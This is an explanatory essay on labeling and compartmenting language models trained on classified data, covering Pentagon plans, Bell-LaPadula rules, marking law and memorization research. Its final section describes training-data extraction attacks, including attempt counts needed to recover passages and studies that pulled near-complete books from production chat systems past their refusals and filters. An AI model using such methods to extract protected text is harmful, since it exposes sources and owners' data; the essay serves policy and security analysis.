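# Compartmentation and need-to-know when classified knowledge is in a model's weights

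## How secrets are divided, and how a model takes in what it reads

Compartmentation splits classified information into separately guarded subsets, so that people trusted with one subset have no right to see the others. It works alongside need-to-know, a decision that a particular person requires certain information for an authorized task. Both practices developed around documents, which an archive or a computer system can store separately and release one at a time. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does not store its training documents as separate items. Training on them changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights have no access list. Anyone allowed to query the model may therefore be able to extract some information from any document it was trained on.

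The US Department of Defense has a plan that would raise this problem in practice. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a commercial model would be trained on the data inside a data center accredited for such work. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance, an official decision that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level. The department would first run trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Nearly all of this comes from one unnamed official describing an intention.

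Aalok Mehta, who had led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a model might learn an operative's name from human-source intelligence and then give it to someone in a part of the Defense Department that is not supposed to have it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes his concern as being about a single model that serves the whole department, including people without the right clearance. Mehta thought leaks to the outside world would be easier to prevent, since the trained copies would exist only for military use.

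Much of the optimism about classified models concerns only the easier half of the problem, keeping outsiders out. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an opinion piece from a military communications association, the Army program manager Brandon Stackpole argues that people need only trust the system around the AI, not the AI itself. That system is a network with no internet connection and a training set that cleared people have chosen. These measures may well keep out a foreign intelligence service, but they do nothing to stop an analyst from learning what only a colleague on the same network is permitted to see.

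### Whether the training has begun

No public report up to early December 2026 shows that a model has been trained on classified data. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because such a training run could itself be classified. Still, the public steps look like preparation for one. On October 27 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud services can operate on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists among the study's topics the facilities that vendors need, their access to customer data across those networks, and the governance of AI models. The study began in late November and is scheduled to run for twelve months.

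Companies already offer agencies tools for training their own models. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes a product that trains and fine-tunes models inside an agency's own perimeter, including on classified and disconnected networks, and lets the agency set who may view each piece of information. Those permissions apply to records, and it is unclear whether they can still limit access to the information once a model has been trained on it. The product's launch does not show that any agency has tried such training.

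The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed an agreement on February 27, 2026, that permits use of its services across the military's classified networks. One section has the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", and the government blacked out everything beneath it. "Refinement" could mean further training, but nothing in the released text shows what data, if any, would be used.

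The nuclear weapons laboratories have gone furthest in public toward training on data that they cannot freely share. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have built a joint prototype by federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the changed weights. The software averages the three sets and returns the result for another round. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) quotes Si Hammond of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, on the need for "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". But an August update, Carlson's *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (2026), lists about two billion tokens (word fragments) of recent scientific preprints and an initial 150 million tokens of Sandia's own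 data, and does not mention classified material.

Carlson says the project aims to share the model without sharing the data. That is possible only to the extent that the data cannot be recovered from the weights. The laboratories evidently know this, since Sandia Lab News reports that research continues into ensuring that the model will not memorize or replicate its training data.

Using a finished model on a classified network is different from training one on classified data, and it is already happening. The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos has run OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network since August 2025, according to NNSA (2025). Agreements to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks followed in May 2026, with seven companies according to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) and eight according to ExecutiveGov's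 *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Decoder reports that models in these deployments answer questions about classified data without learning from it. Even a fine-tuned model need not have learned anything secret. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 for military work, and DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that officials were already using the result in several classified environments, well before the first known plan to train such models on classified data.

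The Pentagon's break with Anthropic illustrates the difference. Anthropic's model Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, the platform on which the Pentagon organizes intelligence. The two sides fell out early in 2026 over limits on Claude's use, but the military kept using it for months while moving its classified systems to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Michael put the move at about 90 percent complete. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, as saying that such tools are not simple to swap. But the intelligence stayed in Maven while the model changed. If Claude had learned it through training, the retired model's weights would also have held a copy of sorts.

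GenAI.mil, the chat platform that the Pentagon offers to more than three million personnel, is a separate system for unclassified work, so its growth is not evidence about whether models are trained on secrets. Its versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* as the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more than 1.7 million people had used the platform within nine months.

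### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The American rules on access come mainly from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which was still in force in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon's October 2026 classification memo adds tools for making classification decisions but does not replace the order. The order sets three levels according to the harm officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure. Confidential applies to damage to national security, Secret to serious damage, and Top Secret to exceptionally grave damage. Nuclear weapons design falls partly outside this scheme, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which matters for the three laboratories.

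A person may have access to classified information under the order if they meet three conditions: an agency head or delegate has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. The first condition is what people usually mean by a clearance, and it is not enough by itself. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine acoustics has no right to read a Top Secret cable about trade talks, because no authorized task requires it. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* explains that a contractor must hold a clearance for the firm as well as clearances for designated staff, so the engineers who would run a training job must be granted access like anyone else. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* accordingly promises cleared engineers and cleared safety researchers.

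Officials put information in a compartment when it is too sensitive to leave to case-by-case judgments of need. A compartment is a named subset of information that people may see only after formal admission, whatever their clearance. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect sources and methods, such as intelligence from a particular kind of satellite or reports from human agents. A few senior officials may also set up special access programs, which apply similar limits to things like an unannounced weapon. Need-to-know still applies inside a compartment, so two people admitted to it may work from different files.

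Two more restrictions are marked on the document itself. Under originator control, the agency that produced the information must consent before a receiving agency passes it on. Without that marking, the order lets the receiving agency share it with other eligible readers. The other restriction is based on nationality. NOFORN bars release to foreign nationals, while a marking that begins REL TO names the countries whose officials may have the document. An Australian officer on exchange in Washington can hold a high clearance and still have no access to a NOFORN report.

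All of this depends on correct markings, and the Pentagon acknowledges that its markings are often wrong. An Air Force notice from August 2026, summarized by ExecutiveGov, attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated programs, and put the backlog of paper records at about 140 million pages. A marking error normally misdirects only the document it is on, but in a training set it affects weights that every user shares.

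### Labels and dominance

Computer security turned these rules into something a machine can check. Each document, system and person carries a label, the pair of a classification level and a set of compartments. Write it as (ℓ, K), with ℓ for the level and K for the set. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

(ℓ₁, K₁) ≥ (ℓ₂, K₂) exactly when ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and K₂ ⊆ K₁.

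Security labels, which combine a level with compartments, can't always be ranked the way levels can. Top Secret with compartment A and Top Secret with compartment C have the same level, but neither dominates the other.

In this example, four analysts hold Top Secret clearances, and there are three Top Secret compartments, A, B and C. Ana belongs to A, Ben to A and B, Cho to C, and Dia to all three. Ben's label dominates Ana's, Dia's dominates all the others, and Cho's can't be ranked against Ana's or Ben's. If we ignore need-to-know and the other restrictions, their labels let them read Top Secret documents as follows.

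| Compartments on the document | Ana (A) | Ben (A, B) | Cho (C) | Dia (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | no | yes | yes |
| A and B | no | yes | no | yes |
| A and C | no | no | no | yes |
| B and C | no | no | no | yes |
| A, B and C | no | no | no | yes |

As the row for A and C shows, Ana may read A and Cho may read C, but neither may read a report that draws on both. Three compartments give eight possible sets at a single level, and n compartments give 2ⁿ. Thirty would give more than a billion, although any real organization uses only a small fraction of them.

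David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked on Air Force computer security at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s, built the standard formal model on this ordering. Their rule for reading, known as "no read up", allows a user, or a program acting for a user, to read a document only if the reader's label dominates the document's. Their rule for writing, "no write down", allows a program to write to a document only if the document's label dominates the program's. For example, Dia may not save a note to a file that carries only A while working with all three compartments open.

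The write rule applies even to Dia, whom the government trusts with everything, mainly to guard against the software she runs. A program that she runs inherits her access, and a hidden flaw or a malicious instruction in it could copy a C report into a file that Ana can open. The write rule blocks that copy whether it is accidental or deliberate. Under Bell and LaPadula's model, Dia can still write to Ana by starting a session at a lower label, with only A open, because that session cannot reach anything from B or C. The model also has an access table that specifies which users may open which files, and this table can enforce need-to-know within a compartment. Trusted programs are exempt from the write rule because someone has verified that they will not misuse the exemption.

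The two rules are awkward to apply to a language model. Answering Ana is a form of writing to her, so if the program that answers her has taken in documents from C, the write rule forbids the answer unless the program is a trusted one. The reason to trust it would have to come from evidence about how models behave. The rules don't settle which label the weights should carry in the meantime.

### How text gets into a model

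Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The training software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. The software then calculates a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The software adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts and style all in this way. Training on a single document may change every weight, and no weight is reserved for one document, so there is nowhere in the weights to attach a marking such as "compartment C".

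Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of documents. It can use exactly the same arithmetic as the original training, with less text and a narrower purpose. In Stackpole's sketch for classified work, the model learns first from unclassified military writing, then from curated classified documents on an isolated system, and then from cleared analysts who rank and correct its answers. Secrets can also enter the model at this last stage, which is easy to overlook. An analyst who ranks one answer above another because of something she read in B puts a trace of B into the weights, even if no B document is in the training set. Some projects use methods between pretraining and fine-tuning. The three laboratories mostly use continued pretraining, which runs the original next-token exercise on new material. Carlson reports better performance from reinforcement learning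 with a second model as the judge, at a much higher training cost.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train on chosen data while the original model stays fixed. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation, in 2021. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The adapter replaces W with W + UV, where U has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and V has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Only U and V change during training, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. This is attractive for compartments because whatever the adapter learned from B sits in a separate file, which the system can attach for Ben and leave off for Ana. But an adapter trained on B and C together has the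 old difficulty, because nothing in the file separates what it learned from B from what it learned from C.

The input window is the text available to a model when it produces an answer. It holds the user's question, any documents that the user or the software has supplied, and the conversation so far. The model can use all of this text, often very accurately, but producing an answer does not change its weights, so nothing from the session remains in the model afterward. In this sense, the models now on classified networks read secrets without learning them. Copies of the text may remain in chat histories and system logs, which are ordinary records that an administrator can label. If a later training run uses those logs, their contents pass into the weights.

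Retrieval software fills the input window automatically. It searches a store of documents for the passages that best match a question and places them in the window with the question. Terrier, a chat tool on the classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, helps weapons researchers find documents among the millions the lab has accumulated over eight decades. In access-controlled retrieval, the system fetches only documents that the user is allowed to read. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, describes this in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* as analysts retrieving only what their job function permits. Ana's question then brings back A documents and Cho's brings back C documents, though both use the same model with the same weights.

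Stackpole recommends combining retrieval with fine-tuning. In his account, the fine-tuned model may not answer from memory; it must first find the classified documents that contain the answer and then cite them. He offers this as a remedy for invented answers, and it is a sensible one, but it is a much weaker barrier between compartments. If the fine-tuning covered A, B and C, and Ana asks a question for which the search returns only A documents, she will be allowed to open every document the answer cites. But weights that B and C helped to set will still influence the answer's wording, its emphasis and which A documents it connects.

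## What classification a trained model should carry

Before a security officer can put a trained model on a classified network, someone must decide what label its weights should carry. The cautious choice is the combined label of everything in the training set, and the argument for it has three premises.

1. The weights contain information from the training documents.
2. A container takes a label that dominates the labels of all its contents.
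3. Anyone who can query the model may obtain what it contains.

If all three hold, only people who belong to every compartment in the training set may use the model. For example, if developers train a model on Top Secret documents from compartments A, B and C, Dia is the only one of the four analysts who may use it.

For documents with labels (ℓ₁, K₁) to (ℓₙ, Kₙ), the lowest label that dominates them all is

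(max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ), K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ).

The model takes on the compartments of every document it was trained on, so a single C report among a million A reports is enough to bar Ana from using it. The model can be released only to foreign countries that every training document allows. If one document is releasable to Australia and Britain and another to Britain and Canada, the model is releasable only to Britain, and one NOFORN document rules out Britain too. Every agency that put originator control on a document could also expect a say before the model went to another agency.

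People who work on such systems tend to take the combined label for granted. Amaya and McDonald (2025) write in *Securing Sensitive AI* that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". They work for ECS, a contractor that sells help with securing these models, and their examples are mostly image models. In 2024 Breaking Defense quoted Stephen Wallace, chief technology officer of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, asking how he could feed a model his most critical data and be sure it "doesn't walk right out the door". Amaya, McDonald and Wallace were thinking of adversaries, but the combined label also excludes Ana, who isn't one, so its premises are worth testing.

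### Whether the weights hold anything secret

Training on a document changes the weights, so in a weak sense they always contain something from it. The argument depends on the stronger claim that they contain the secret part. Much of a Top Secret document may not be secret. Under the binding federal rules in eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, writers mark each paragraph separately, and a Top Secret report can include paragraphs marked Unclassified. A model trained on such a report might learn when the monsoon begins, how analysts lay out a summary, or how they express doubt, without learning anything that needs protection. On this view, the weights hold statistics and skills, much as an analyst who leaves a program still knows how to write a good report.

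The analyst remembers the secrets too, so the comparison with her is less reassuring than it seems. The training software applies the same penalty to every token, whether the paragraph is Unclassified or Top Secret, so nothing in the procedure steers the model toward the harmless parts. Researchers have to measure how much a particular model retains.

Until it has been measured whether the weights contain the classified information in the training documents, someone must decide whether to err toward a higher or lower classification. Under *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), officials must choose the lower level when they have significant doubt about the right one, and must not classify information at all when they have significant doubt about the need. These rules don't justify a lower classification for the weights, because they cover doubt about how much protection information needs,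 which officials have already decided for the training documents. The order has no rule for resolving doubt about whether the weights contain that information.

Amaya and McDonald would keep a model classified at the same level as its training data by default and downgrade it only in rare, mission-critical cases. The agency would first have to identify what makes the data sensitive, such as the objects in an image, the sensor that took it, or its resolution and location. It would then need technical evidence that the model neither contains nor reveals that information, and after that it would have to test the model adversarially and keep monitoring it. This seems workable for an image model whose data is secret for one reason, such as the sharpness of a satellite's camera. A language model trained on a million reports is much harder to downgrade, because officials may have classified those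 reports for thousands of reasons and the agency would need evidence on each.

### Whether a weight file is a derivative document

The second premise is settled law for ordinary containers. A report with Secret and Confidential paragraphs is Secret overall, according to eCFR, and a hard drive or USB stick takes the highest classification of anything stored on it. But an analyst can separate the contents of these containers, for example by copying the Confidential paragraph into a new document, where it keeps its lower marking. Nobody can extract the part of the weights that came from A and give it to Ana, so the combined label is more restrictive for a model than for a report or a drive.

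It is less clear that a weight file counts as this kind of container. The closest legal concept is derivative classification, which covers most new documents written from classified sources. Obama's order defines this as quoting, rewording or "generating in new form" classified information in new material, then marking that material to match its sources. Plain copying does not count.

Several of the order's other definitions are broad enough to cover weights. A document is any recorded information, whatever the medium or method of recording, and information includes any knowledge that can be communicated. A weight file is certainly recorded, but it is harder to say whether it contains the classified information in a new form. The fact that nobody can read a secret in a list of numbers doesn't settle this, because a compressed Secret report can't be read directly either and is still classified.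 But decompressing a file returns the same report every time, while a model may return a passage, a paraphrase, an invention or nothing.

The most natural reading is that weights count as derivative material to the extent that someone can extract classified information from them. If so, the legal question depends on the technical question of what can be extracted. A model that can restate a C report falls under the definition, and a model that took only its prose style from C probably does not. Leaving the weights unmarked would not help, because under the order, information keeps its classification level even when other required markings are missing.

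If the weights were treated as a derivative document, someone would have to put their name or identifier to the classification and attach a list of the sources. That person would presumably be the engineer who ran the training job or that engineer's superior. Hiring a company to do the training would not avoid this, because the rules for contractors on eCFR impose the same duty to carry markings forward and list sources. At 1,000 tokens per document, a training set of 150 million tokens would need a list of 150,000 entries. A computer could print that in minutes, but a reader could not tell from it which entry lay behind a particular answer.

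The model would take its declassification date from the source that stays classified longest. Reports that would clearly reveal a human source carry a special marking instead of a date, and the marking rules give it precedence over every other declassification instruction. One such report in the training set would leave the whole model without a declassification date, even if every other document was due for declassification in ten years. Nuclear weapons data has a similar effect, because the rules bar automatic declassification of documents that mix it with other classified information. They also tell agencies to avoid such mixing where practicable. The three weapons laboratories would face this problem if they trained a model on both kinds of information.

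An agency could avoid the puzzle by classifying the weights directly, through original classification. This is the first decision that information needs protection, and only officials with written authority may make it. Such an official could decide that a model reveals, say, the capabilities of a weapons system, and set the level according to the damage that disclosure would cause. The weights would then have a firm legal status, but they would still contain C information, and the agency would still have to keep Ana from extracting any of it.

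### Querying a model and holding its weights

Amaya and McDonald distinguish between querying a model and holding its weight file, which the third premise treats as equivalent. Someone limited to queries can sometimes work out whether a particular item was in the training data, or approximate a sensitive image. Someone with the weights can examine them directly, and may reconstruct training data or discover properties of the whole collection, such as the characteristics of a hidden sensor. The agency can limit, log and filter queries, but it loses these controls once a copy of the file leaves its custody.

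So a query interface reveals less than the weights do, but it may still give Ana access to C, because the order defines access strictly, as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". She can have access to C without learning anything from it. If she sits in a room with C reports in a locked cabinet, the lock removes the opportunity. When she uses a model trained on C, the only safeguards are the model's tendency not to reveal C and any filters the agency has added. An official who wants to give her an account needs evidence that these work about as well as a lock.

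A shared system doesn't have to exclude everyone who lacks full access to its contents. A database can hold both A and C records while Ana queries only the A records, because each record has its own label and the software checks it before returning anything. The disk then has a higher label than Ana does, but this breaks no rule. A language model has no labeled records to check, so the database example doesn't show that a model can be shared in the same way.

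### Modes of operation

Security officials faced a similar problem when people first shared computers, and they responded by approving each system for a particular mode of operation. *A Guide to Understanding Information System Security Officer Responsibilities* (Lee, Flahavin and Lane, 1992), a handbook for the National Computer Security Center, sets out the modes. The fewer permissions all users have in common, the more access the machine itself must control. The last column below applies the modes to a model trained on A, B and C.

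| Mode | What every user must hold for all the data | What the system must control | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Clearance, formal admission and need-to-know | Nothing further | Dia, if her work requires all of it |
| System-high | Clearance and formal admission | Need-to-know | Dia |
| Partitioned | Clearance | Need-to-know and sensitivity of the data | Ana, Ben, Cho and Dia |
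| Multilevel | No common permission for all the data | Need-to-know, formal admission and sensitivity of the data | All four, and a colleague with only a Secret clearance |

Intelligence agencies called their version of the partitioned mode "compartmented". In 1992 terms, a model for the four analysts would need one of these two modes, because the analysts differ only in their compartments. A single model for the whole Defense Department, the case that worried Aalok Mehta, would need the multilevel mode, because its users would also differ in clearance.

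Giving the model a combined label amounts to operating it in system-high mode, and even that may be too permissive. In that mode the machine must still keep people from information they don't need. An access list does this easily for files but not for weights, so Dia could ask the model about an agent whose case is unrelated to her work. Unless other software can enforce need-to-know on the answers, the model is suitable only for dedicated mode, where every user needs everything in the training set. If the training set is large and varied, there may be no such user.

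The modes go back to Pentagon directives of the same period, and two provisions of the Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) bear on training. No classified data could enter a system until someone had designated its classification, and any change that affected the approved safeguards required a new approval before the system could resume operation. If officials applied these rules to a model, the training documents would arrive with labels, but the labels would not carry over to the weights. Each round of training that brought in a new compartment would also require a new approval, which would burden laboratories that want to retrain constantly.

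### What label the answers should carry

Restricting the model to Dia does not solve the problem, because Dia writes for other people. Suppose she asks it to shorten an unclassified parking notice about Ana's car. If every answer inherits the model's label, the shortened notice is Top Secret with compartments A, B and C, and she may not send it to Ana. The same would happen to a translated newspaper article or a corrected spreadsheet formula. People would soon stop using the model for such work or ignore the label. Ignoring it would be worse for security, because they would learn that markings mean nothing.

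Existing rules for databases come close to requiring this result. When software assembles a page in response to a query, the regulation in eCFR requires agencies to show the page's actual classification if they have a mechanism for determining it. Otherwise, they must mark the page with the highest level in the database and put a warning at the top. The regulation was written with relational databases in mind, but a model's answer is also text that software produces on request. For a database, the mechanism can simply combine the labels of the records returned. When a model answers from its weights, every training document may have contributed, so the same calculation gives the combined label of the whole training set.

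Another drawback of the default is that nobody may use such a page as a source for derivative classification. Dia could read the model's answer but could not base the markings of her own report on it. She would have to find the underlying document or look up the subject in a classification guide, the official list of which facts about a subject are classified and at what level. National Academies training slides give human writers a similar instruction not to rely on memory when they classify, however tempting that is. An answer from the weights is no easier to trace to a source than a recollection. Retrieval helps because an answer that draws on three cited documents at least gives Dia three sets of markings to check.

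Labeling answers one at a time has good legal grounds. Obama's order requires classifiers to prepare material for the lowest possible level whenever practicable, and the marking rules already treat some online systems this way. A chat room on a classified network displays the highest level allowed on the system, but a saved or printed conversation is marked according to what people wrote in it. Web pages are likewise classified by their own content, regardless of what they link to. By analogy, the parking notice should be unclassified once someone has established that it contains nothing else.

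That someone could be Dia. She wrote the request and can compare the notice with the original, so a short edit is easy to check. A ten-page assessment is much harder to check, because a sentence in it may depend, without a citation, on a C report she has never opened.

Software could do some of the checking. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on October 7 that the Department of Defense would test AI for managing its classification processes. If such a tool could reliably mark a model's answers, it might supply the mechanism that the database rule requires. In 1988 the department already allowed software to extract less sensitive data from a system holding intelligence compartments, if officials had approved this when they accredited the system and the system met a minimum security rating. That rating required the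 machine to keep labels on its data, which weights lack. The checking software would instead have to recognize a C fact from its content, so it would need information about what is secret in C and would carry the combined label itself. In Bell and LaPadula's terms it would be a trusted program, and its mistakes would disclose classified information.

Checking a model's answers can also lead to a higher label for the model. A blog post from Canisius describes a Top Secret model that reviews the answers of a Secret model. If the reviewer finds Top Secret information in an answer, the post argues, the Secret model must be Top Secret too, and its operators must take it offline and begin sanitizing the machine. This may go too far, since the model might have inferred the information from lower-level facts without ever having read it. But an agency that starts with a low label on the weights should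 expect its own tests to produce evidence that the label is too low.

Labeling answers individually mainly helps Dia, who can share more of what she produces. It helps Ana only if the check comes before she sees the answer and works even when she tries to defeat it.

### Official guidance

No public American rule appears to state how agencies should mark the weights of a model trained on classified documents, or the text that the model produces. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that sets marking standards for the whole executive branch, would be the natural office to write one. Its notice of March 30, 2026, on AI and classified information deals mainly with what people type into these systems (ISOO 2026). It bars agency staff from entering classified information into a system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the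 agency's control, or to any environment not accredited to handle such information.

The notice comes closest to discussing training when it sorts AI systems into types. An open system may update its outputs or internal parameters from new information. A closed system stays fixed unless its developers or administrators change it, and an asymmetric system takes in outside information without passing on what its users supply. These categories help an official work out where a user's question might end up, but not what classification the model should carry. A model trained on A, B and C and then frozen counts as a closed system, and Ana could still ask it about C.

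ISOO left the details to agencies. It advised them to bring their information officers and classification staff together and update their policies, and reminded them that the existing order and regulations apply in full to AI systems. Agencies therefore have general rules written for documents, drives and databases, and most of those rules make the highest level the default. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may have written something more specific in classified form. Allied governments have their own marking systems, so an American rule would not settle how Britain or Australia should label a model trained partly on their reports.

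An agency can act without waiting for ISOO, because the order already lets an official with original classification authority approve a classification guide. A guide could cover a family of models and specify which training sets give the weights which label, how long the label lasts, and who may mark an answer at a lower level. To write it, the agency would have to state how much classified information it believes a model reveals.

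## How much of its training data a model retains and can reveal

Any figure for how much a model reveals depends on what counts as revealing. Suppose a report in compartment C names a clerk in a foreign port authority who photographed a shipment of missile parts. A model trained on the report might reproduce the sentence about the clerk word for word, which is called verbatim memorization. It might also identify the clerk in different words when a user asks who saw the shipment. Either answer exposes the clerk. Or training might only have improved the model's general skill, such as how well it writes about ports, which exposes nobody. Most experiments count only copied text, because a computer can check it against the original, so a low count doesn't rule out that the model would reveal the clerk in a paraphrase.

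*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. To separate memorization from this kind of skill, the paper compares the trained model with a reference that captures the general patterns in the data. It measures memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves over the reference when encoding a particular text. If the reference gives a clerk's name a probability of one in a million, the name takes about 20 bits to encode. If the trained model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the name takes about 10 bits, so the model has memorized about 10 bits of it.

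### What counts as extraction

Extraction means recovering training content by querying a model or examining its weights. The usual test is based on a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A passage is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, choosing the most probable token at every step, reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens that came before it in the training data. Later papers call this discoverable extraction and usually supply 50 tokens and look for the next 50.

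Extractable memorization, a term Milad Nasr and colleagues introduced in 2023, is broader. It includes any passage that some prompt can draw out, whether or not the person asking has seen the original. Morris and colleagues think this definition is too broad, since a model can repeat the word "cat" a thousand times when asked without showing that it remembered anything.

An agency can run the discoverable test on its own model because it has the training documents. Ana has never read the C report, so she can't supply the words that precede the clerk's name, and the test may overstate what she would get by asking. But the test makes only one attempt, so it may instead understate what she would get.

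Chat systems usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely a passage is to appear at least once in n attempts. If a single attempt produces it with probability q, and the attempts are independent, that chance is

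1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

To reach a chance of p, someone needs at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) attempts.

In one example, the open model Pythia 12B fails the standard test on a 50-token passage. It gets the first 36 tokens right but ranks the correct 37th token second, and its output then diverges from the original. With random sampling, the model produces the whole passage with probability 0.162. Extracting it therefore takes about six attempts on average, with 4 attempts giving an even chance of success and 14 giving a 90 percent chance. If the probability were 0.001, an even chance would take 693 attempts and a 90 percent chance 2,302. An analyst sending 100 queries a day would reach 2,302 in just over three weeks.

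The number of attempts also makes a large difference across a whole collection. On 10,000 emails from the Enron archive, which was in Pythia's training data, the standard test recovered 1.3 percent from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while unlimited attempts would have recovered up to 9.04 percent. A cap on queries would therefore lower the risk. Hayes and colleagues also checked that the model wasn't producing the right words by chance, and found that emails from outside the training data came out less than 1 percent of the time, even at the most permissive settings.

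Exact matching also misses passages that the model reproduces with one word changed, though such a change would not protect a source. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts close matches as well, which raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. The model had no chance of reproducing some passages exactly but a more than 85 percent chance of reproducing them nearly word for word.

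### From early measurements to whole books

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how much training text they could recover from the GPT-Neo family of open models. Their main sample deliberately included a lot of repeated text. In that sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages recovered by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the number of times a passage appeared in the training set. Longer prompts recovered more passages, 33 percent with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450.

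Good guessing could not explain these results. A GPT-2 model trained on different data completed about 6 percent of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. The 6-billion-parameter model in the GPT-Neo family had memorized at least 1 percent of its entire training set.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers added data, the total stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on roughly 7 terabytes of text, about 2,000 times as much. The 3.6-gigabyte estimate is a large extrapolation, since the models trained on random tokens had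 at most 20 million parameters.

When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, memorization of individual passages declined once a model's capacity was full and it began to learn general patterns. With a large training set and no duplicates, their models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the kind of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels instead of random text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

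Ordinary training sets do contain duplicates, and famous books show their effect on memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated how likely the model was to produce the second half of the window when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

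Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers recovered a near-perfect copy of the latter. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 50 percent covered 43 percent of *Harry Potter*, but only 0.12 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same training collection. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the model's training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

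Commercial chat systems have refusals and filters that are supposed to stop them from reproducing training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The best runs recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed, so these numbers don't rank the systems. Most of the experiments, on a dozen or so books, recovered 10 percent or less. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the result still shows that safeguards on a widely used product can fail to prevent the extraction of text held in a model's weights.

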